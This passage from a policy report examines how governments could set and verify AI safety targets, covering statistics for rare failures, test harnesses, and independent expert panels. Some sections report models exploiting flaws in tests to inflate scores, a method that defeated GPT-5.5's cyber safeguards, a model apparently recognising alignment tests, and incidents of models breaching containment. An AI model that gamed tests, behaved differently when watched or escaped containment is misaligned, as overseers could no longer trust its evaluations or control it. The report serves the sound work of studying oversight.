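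Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), gives several reasons for refusing. Britain has no self-driving vehicles operating at scale, and trials would be too small to give statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to find because danger varies by type of road and police collision records are patchy. Above all, collision statistics would arrive too late, because the transport secretary has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it is in use.

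These reasons are convincing for authorisation but weaker afterwards. The act also requires the government to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. By then the collisions will have happened, so a number could be useful, at least once there are enough vehicles.

The department's approach openly assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is a plausible guess, whereas arithmetic connects the nuclear sub-targets to their goal. A self-driving car might indicate, brake and give way perfectly, then fail to recognise an overturned lorry that a human driver would notice. The department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

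The baseline is also hard to observe, because collision statistics mix careful drivers with careless ones. The department cites research by Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis in the United States. The research found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is impressive evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, but it is less certain how they compare with the driver described in the act.

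### A numerical target for AI

Leading AI companies already have thresholds, but most describe what a model can do instead of how much harm it may cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed that line. OpenAI does define "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down because OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition or state how likely such harm is.

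In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much harm an AI model adds through cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the cost of each success. They do this for a world without the model and a world with it, and the difference is the added harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attempt 100,000 ransomware attacks a year on small businesses, 1% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly harm is $500 million. A new model then lets criminals make 150,000 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 1.5%. Successful attacks rise from 1,000 to 2,250 and the yearly harm rises to $1.125 billion, so the model has added $625 million in yearly harm.

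A modest improvement in a model's abilities can greatly increase the share of attacks that succeed, because an attack usually has several stages and fails if any of them fails. If each of four stages works half the time, about 6% of attacks succeed. If a model raises the chance of success at every stage to 60%, about 13% succeed, about double the original share.

The next factor is how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues give each kind of release an exposure score, with public access set at 1. Restricting the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked should lower the score, while publishing the model for anyone to copy and modify could raise it above 1. If the government capped the added harm from these ransomware attacks at $100 million, the developer would have to reduce the exposure score to 0.16, because 16% of $625 million is $100 million.

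The real estimate by Anterola and colleagues covers many types of attack. They assume that cybercrime without AI assistance costs the world $500 billion a year, and they use the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

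An outcome-based target gives a developer a goal to design for, much as the limit on core damage does for a reactor designer. The developer can work on how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users defeat the model's safeguards, and how well it protects the model from theft. An auditor could then ask for figures on all three.

The 1.5% figure is much less reliable. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative, and the exposure scores are their own guesses. The $500 billion figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure scales inversely with it, so it could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 0.75%, even if every other guess were right. The finding that public release would exceed the $1 billion limit is more robust. It holds across that whole range, though it too depends on their assumptions about how much the model helps attackers.

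The $1 billion limit comes from laws such as California's SB 53 of 2025, which count an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues apply the same figure to all added harm over a year, and they acknowledge that this is a different quantity from the damage caused by one incident. A legislature that sets this threshold for a catastrophe also hasn't agreed to allow that much harm every year, so someone would have to ask whether it does.

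Expected harm is also a questionable measure for the worst risks. It treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, although a society could absorb the first far more easily. The nuclear advisory committee meant its extra weight for large accidents to address this. An AI target could also give large accidents extra weight, or it could add a separate limit on the probability of a disaster above a certain size.

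Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, within a fixed computing budget, often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. They don't use the dollar figures as the trigger, perhaps because those are so uncertain. Success in the simulation is a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for a harm nobody can observe directly or in time. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. The first to do so were GPT-5.5, in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, in six of ten. The trigger is much easier to audit than a forecast of global crime, but it limits what a model can do without extra safeguards, and nobody can say precisely how many dollars or lives that limit would save.

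The method fails for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing rather than an estimate of harm. A government that insisted on numerical outcome targets would therefore have to invent numbers for some of the risks that worry people most, or leave those risks out.

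### When a different kind of rule works better

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the choice between outcome-based, process-based and management-based rules depends on whether the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost and whether the regulated companies are alike. If the government can measure the result, it should usually set an outcome-based target, since companies can then look for the cheapest way to meet it. If it can't, but the companies are similar, it can use process-based rules that tell all of them to take the same precautions. If results are hard to measure and companies differ a lot, it should generally use management-based rules, which make each company plan for its own risks.

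In more recent work with Colton Crum, Coglianese puts AI in the last group. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed requirements, and that management-based rules are flexible enough to keep up. This is persuasive for AI as a whole, which ranges from spam filters to surgical robots, but less so for particular uses. Governments can count car crashes, for example, and the few companies that build frontier models are similar enough that one required test might suit them all.

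New Zealand's leaky buildings show the risk of setting an outcome that inspectors can't check in time. In 1991 the country replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and builders could choose how. Local councils or private certifiers approved the work. Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of homes with smooth, plaster-like cladding over untreated timber. Water got trapped behind the cladding and rotted the frames. An official estimate in 2009 put the cost at about NZ$11 billion.

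Everyone agreed that houses should be dry, but a leaky house looks the same as a sound one when an inspector approves it, and the rot could take years to appear. By then the builder had often gone out of business. The outcome-based code was only partly to blame, since a change in timber standards had allowed the untreated frames. New Zealand kept a performance-based code when it replaced its building law in 2004, but it tightened the checks and started licensing builders and designers. A target of this kind needs either an early sign of failure or someone who will still be there to pay for the damage.

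An inspector can check compliance with a process-based rule today, by finding out whether a developer ran a required test or restricted access to a model, whereas a limit on deaths from AI-assisted attacks might give no information until an attack happens. Even in aviation, regulators use fixed requirements where they can't calculate probabilities. The FAA couldn't define scenarios for assessing emergency lighting and escape equipment against its usual targets, because too many things can lead to the evacuation of an aircraft. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it lets manufacturers follow a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous the more dangerous a fault would be.

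AI, like the systems the FAA regulates, is too complex to test exhaustively, which makes the FAA's reliance on procedures seem like a natural model. But the FAA has a long record of safe flights to suggest that its procedures work, and nobody has comparable evidence for any procedure in AI safety.

The NRC's compromise may therefore suit AI better than a choice between the two. Developers would have to follow specific rules now, including required tests and limits on access, and a favourable risk estimate would not excuse them from any of these rules. The government would separately publish the level of harm it would accept and use it to judge the rules. If estimated or actual harm exceeded that level even though every developer fully complied, the rules would be inadequate and the government would have to change them.

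## Can anyone verify that an AI system meets an outcome target?

Suppose a government sets a target of no more than one conversation in a million in which a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. A verifier runs a million test conversations and finds no failures. A chatbot that failed twice as often as the target allows would still have about a 14% chance of passing this test.

### The rule of three

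To work out how long the test should be, let *p* be the probability that any one conversation goes wrong. The probability that it goes well is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The verifier wants to rule out failure rates so high that a clean result would be a fluke, and statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. The highest failure rate that the verifier can't rule out is therefore the one for which

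(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Drug companies have to apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, for example, the drug could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000.

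Verifying a target of one failure in a million conversations requires three million conversations without a failure. If one failure occurs, the verifier needs about 4.7 million conversations to reach the same confidence. Chatbots that meet the target can also fail the test. One that exactly meets it has only a 5% chance of passing the three-million-conversation test, and one that is ten times safer fails about a quarter of the time. A developer that wants to pass has to aim for a failure rate well below the target or pay for a longer test.

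A computer can hold three million conversations fairly quickly, but testing self-driving cars on the road takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer.

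Waymo has now almost covered the first distance. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million miles, though The Drive thought the main lesson was how limited the data were. Waymo still considers its mileage too low to compare deaths alone. Its record is strong evidence about injuries, but Waymo could collect that evidence only by running a large commercial service.

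### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial and that the test resembles real use. Users of AI systems break both assumptions. A user who finds a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can repeat it and tell others, so one failure may lead to thousands more.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who runs three million conversations based on a few hundred prompts may therefore learn little about the prompts left out.

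Asking each question only once is also misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely reply, but when the researchers collected 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With fewer than about a thousand replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more it looked less safe, so a verifier who stopped early would have recommended the wrong model.

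A test covers only one version of a model, so strictly speaking the count should start again after every update. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. This is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it gives little assurance about a recent update.

Better statistics can reduce the number of replies a test needs. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful replies and then correct for the alteration. For example, if the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. They can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from just 500 replies. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a verifier can't use it on a commercial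 model unless the developer cooperates or is legally required to.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test is likely to miss. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply, fit a curve to the ten most dangerous prompts and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to decide whether a system passes or fails. The forecasts also assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

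### Harms too rare to count

A government can count frequent harms after release. If a chatbot exactly met the target of one failure per million conversations, and children had a billion conversations with it a year, it would fail about a thousand times a year. Each failure could hurt a child, but the government would have enough cases to measure the failure rate and order the developer to reduce it.

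Counting incidents works poorly for catastrophes. If two years passed without a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 attacks a year by the rule of three, so the absence of attacks would be very little evidence that the risk was low. The first attack would be much more informative, but it would come too late to help the victims. A verifier has to use a proxy measure instead, such as a test of whether a model can help with a difficult step in making a weapon.

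The proxy has to measure something the harm depends on. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outside reviewers ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. Similarly, a hacking competition may test skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real company.

If attackers can't succeed without help on a particular step, a model's low score on that step is reassuring, however well it does on others. A high score is harder to interpret, because attackers may still fail at another step. Evaluators also need separate evidence that the step would stop attackers, since a model might suggest a way around it or an attacker might buy the missing skill.

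The relationship also has to hold when developers train their models to pass the test, which was the worry about China's question banks. Secret or newly written questions reduce this risk, though the developer may still know roughly what the test covers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI scores on biology tests looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a later study of people doing biology tasks on computers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with scores from experts, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

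In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

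The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures before failing.

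Models with excellent test scores therefore helped novices only a little, if at all. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show how to handle cells more clearly than text can.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a tenfold benefit for these novices very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would still worry a government.

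The trial also can't show how much later models help, because it used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones. A newer model could plausibly avoid mistakes in DNA sequences, though the physical skills might remain difficult. People with more scientific training or more practice with AI might also benefit more than these participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

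Even a laboratory trial measures a proxy for harm. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project from start to finish. Connecting such results to actual harm requires a forecast. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That estimate is useful for planning, but nobody can verify it by counting outbreaks.

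A trial like this is too slow to repeat for every new model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this one was still running. A government could instead fund a trial every year or two to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

### What a test score depends on

A test score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that outside testers describe the harness and the computing budget along with the score, because changing either can change the result.

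In one set of simulated cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A verifier who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model, a mistake known as under-elicitation. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. If a rule requires extra safeguards above a threshold, a dangerous model could fall below it because the test allowed too few tokens.

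Scores can also be too high. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model may also score too high because it saw the answers during training.

When experts at the AI Security Institute built their own software for attacking GPT-5.5, they found one method that overcame the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed the requests one by one could have missed it. OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some testers deliberately use models with weakened safeguards, so their results don't describe how the public product behaves. A verifier therefore has to test the model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and the finished product to learn what users can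 get from it.

OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, and it asks testers to run at least one test through Codex, its coding tool. But most of its advice would make dangerous abilities easier to detect, which makes the advice more credible.

More troubling, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so Apollo found little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. However, its written reasoning contained moderate or strong signs that it had identified a test of its alignment in 52% of these cases and in none of the comparison cases. This makes the good result less reassuring, because the model may have known what the testers were looking for.

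Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known older example of this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars had passed laboratory tests for years while emitting up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions as the cars drove on ordinary roads.

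Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Investigators can't search a model for the line of code responsible. Measuring what happens in ordinary use could help in both cases. Developers also give METR and Apollo access to some models' written reasoning, which is how Apollo found the signs that models were detecting tests. This works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

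### Evidence after release

The simplest way to learn about ordinary use is to require companies to report incidents. US regulators require operators of self-driving cars to report every crash in which an airbag inflates or someone alleges an injury, along with many minor collisions. Waymo's safety figures use these reports, so other researchers can check the figures. Human drivers report crashes less thoroughly, and the police never hear about roughly a third of those that injure someone.

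Incident reports for AI would be harder to turn into a failure rate. Waymo publishes its mileage, but a regulator counting harmful conversations would also need to know the total number of conversations. Many harms would never appear in the reports. A fraudster who got help from a chatbot won't report it, and the victim probably won't know a chatbot was involved. Reporting is most useful for harms that somebody notices and can trace to a particular system.

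In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and adds more as evidence accumulates, which limits the damage from an undiscovered fault. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* after *n* conversations without a failure. If the next stage has ten times as many conversations, it could produce 30 failures on average, however large *n* is. If it has twice as many, it could produce 6. A regulator might accept 30 rude replies, or even 30 minor collisions, but a staged release is not an acceptable way to discover catastrophic failures, however gradual it is.

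Early users may also be more careful than later ones, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy can't return to an earlier stage. But delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is convincing for a technology that replaces a dangerous activity, but weaker for one that might create a new danger.

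Continuous monitoring looks for failures among real users, so it can catch new attacks and faults introduced by updates. It also gives a model fewer clues that someone is testing it. But rare failures are hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose an automatic monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. If the chatbot exactly meets the one-in-a-million target, the monitor will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real failure. People would have to review the flagged conversations, or a sample of them, and many of these would be children's private messages. The developer also can't monitor copies of the model that other people run on their own computers.

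### Arguing that a system is safe

None of these methods can show before release that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. A developer can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one to explain why its cars are ready for public roads. It also assesses each new software release against set criteria, so it doesn't have to drive another 275 million miles before deciding whether to put the release on the road.

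A safety case can also break an impossible test into smaller ones. Suppose a chatbot has a filter that should block dangerous requests and a model trained to refuse any that get through. If the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those the filter misses, then fewer than one in a million succeed. By the rule of three, a verifier could check each claim with 3,000 clean trials, or 6,000 in all instead of three million. (The overall confidence would be a little lower, since either result could be a fluke.)

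The saving holds only if the verifier's second set of requests consists of ones that have already got past the filter, because a disguise that works on the filter may also work on the model. If the verifier tests the model on ordinary dangerous requests, the multiplication is invalid and the true risk could be closer to 1 in 1,000.

Reviewers of the safety case can look for errors like this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they also find circular arguments, selective use of evidence and overconfidence about what attackers can't do. Some developers treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, which is especially tempting after a short test. But a safety case describes how safeguards are supposed to work, and its reviewers may never try to break them. The government also still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

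For the worst risks, a verifier can check the developer's tests and reasoning but not the outcome itself. The verifier still has to judge whether an untried attack could defeat every safeguard at once. Qualified people may disagree about that, so the result may depend on who chooses the verifier.

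## What can independent expert panels do, and what keeps them independent?

When qualified people disagree about whether a system is safe, a government can appoint a panel of them and ask for a collective judgement. Panels can do at least four jobs, and a panel designed for one may be poorly suited to another.

### Four jobs

A panel can write a standard. For example, independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Drafters need to know what companies can do, so they have to work closely with industry, which makes it hard to stay independent of it.

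A panel can also judge whether a standard written by a private body serves the public goal. For ISO/IEC 42001, it would ask whether a company that followed every procedure could still release a dangerous model. A regulatory market badly needs this review, because it would let a government reject a lax standard without writing a better one. California considered a commission that might have done such reviews, but dropped the commission from SB 813.

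Other panels review a single system, or the report in which a developer argues that its system is safe. They need access to the developer's secrets, and the developer has an interest in who the reviewers are. Finally, a panel can warn the government about a danger that nobody asked it to study. To do this, the panel must be free to choose its own subjects, and the government must be required to respond.

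In all these jobs, panels mostly work with facts that other people have produced. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts, for example by trying to break into a developer's computers, from analysing the evidence as a whole. The two tasks need different skills and perhaps different organisations. Sixty part-time professors could do the analysis quite well, but they would be bad at breaking into computers.

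### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU AI Act set up a panel mainly to advise and warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task). The panel advises on how to test these models and which of them pose "systemic risk", and it can issue a formal warning called a qualified alert.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission chooses up to 60 experts for the panel after a public call for applications, for renewable two-year terms. If qualified people apply, it should appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The members recommend a chair, but the Commission makes the appointment.

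Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. They may not take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to dismiss them for unwelcome advice. It could still decline to reappoint them after two years.

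People who test models for a living are a harder case. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule concerns a member's own contracts, so the Commission has to judge whether a contract held by the member's organisation also matters. It can keep a member off a particular task because of a possible conflict. Excluding everyone with such ties from the whole panel would make it look more independent, but would also remove many of the few people who have tested frontier models.

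A qualified alert needs the votes of a majority of all panel members, or 31 if the panel is full. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, members need only have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. They must give the facts and their reasons. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents, testing the model or requesting changes.

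If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, on which EU countries are represented, and three panel members advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert. The Commission therefore has to make a decision but doesn't have to act on the model. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for a company's documents. The regulation also requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, apart from secrets, but it doesn't expressly mention alerts, so the public might never learn that most of the panel had voted to warn about a model.

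The panel could have difficulty getting evidence for an alert because it can't demand documents from a company directly. A third of the members must authorise a request to the AI Office, which decides whether the panel needs the documents. Only the members assigned to the task, normally three, may then read them. If the panel voted for an alert because of such documents, at least 28 of the 31 members in the majority would not have seen them. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

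The Commission originally intended to rely on these alerts for a year, until its full investigative powers began in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

The panel has since helped with an investigation. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. On 23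 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

Six months is too short to judge the panel, but so far it has helped investigate incidents that were already in the headlines rather than warn of a new danger. The panel has no laboratory of its own, although the Commission can appoint members to test models on its behalf. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, because the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

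### The board California didn't create

California nearly gave a panel more power than the EU did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which now designates verifiers under SB 813. The board's nine members would have included people from the AI industry, the open-source community and universities. The governor and legislative leaders would have shared the appointments.

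The legislature changed the board's role as the bill progressed. An analysis by a California Assembly committee describes amendments that would have put a Frontier Model Division under the board. The final bill dropped the division. Instead, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of covered models and written rules for auditors, and the board would have had to approve these regulations before they took effect.

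The board could therefore have blocked a regulation, while the EU panel can only advise. That power would have protected companies and the public from badly informed rules, but it would also have given members from industry a say over the rules for their own companies. Sharing the appointments was a sensible precaution, because no single politician could have filled the board with allies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence against such a board.

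### Reviews of developers' own risk reports

AI developers have begun to invite reviewers themselves. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low. METR has reviewed several of these reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion and still reject the argument for it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a small, badly designed survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Reviewing another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very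 low but not negligible", but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic prepared changes to both reports, and METR published reviews of the original and revised versions.

These reviews depend on the terms the developer offers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review, though it did neither. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company.

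METR published two reports based on this deeper access in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this are a good reason to have outside reviewers. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

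So the reviewers with the least access could publish everything, while those with the most had to leave out much of their best evidence. This is probably hard to avoid, because reviewers are given deep access in order to see things the company won't publish. Readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement, so it matters more who chose the reviewer and who can end the arrangement.

At present the developer does both. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of this. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model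 is safe*, also reports doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

Voluntary access also creates a dilemma for anyone who rates developers. If a company discloses little, reviewers who make a best guess reward it for hiding bad news, but reviewers who assume the worst may lose credibility. Buck Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated Google poorly on security partly because Google had disclosed so little. He says some people at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously. A government could largely remove this dilemma by making access compulsory and choosing the reviewers itself.

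### Reactors, dirty air and new drugs

In 1956 the reactor safeguards committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure that a new type of reactor could operate safely at a site near Detroit. The Commission allowed construction anyway and didn't publish the report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee a statutory body, giving it the job of reviewing reactor licence applications and requiring that its reports be made public. The reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966, though it caused no known harm to the public.

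The same committee urged the NRC to set numerical safety goals after Three Mile Island. Because the law requires the committee to review applications, regulators can't avoid its advice by not asking for it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum needed for its statutory duties, so the law limited the cuts but didn't prevent them.

The law requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain why if it proposes an air quality standard that differs in an important way from the recommendations of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14, but the EPA kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the EPA because the agency hadn't adequately explained how that limit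 would protect public health. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012.

A duty to explain doesn't always help the panel. The committee also recommended an ozone limit of 60 to 70 parts per billion, but the EPA chose 75 in 2008. The same court upheld the EPA's limit in 2013, partly because the committee hadn't made clear whether its recommendation was based only on science or also on a judgement about policy. An AI safety panel's advice would be harder to dismiss if it separated scientific findings from policy judgements, for example by stating how often a safeguard fails before saying whether that is too often.

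The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks its advisory committees to vote in public, so researchers can count how often it departs from their advice. In a 2019 study, Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee.

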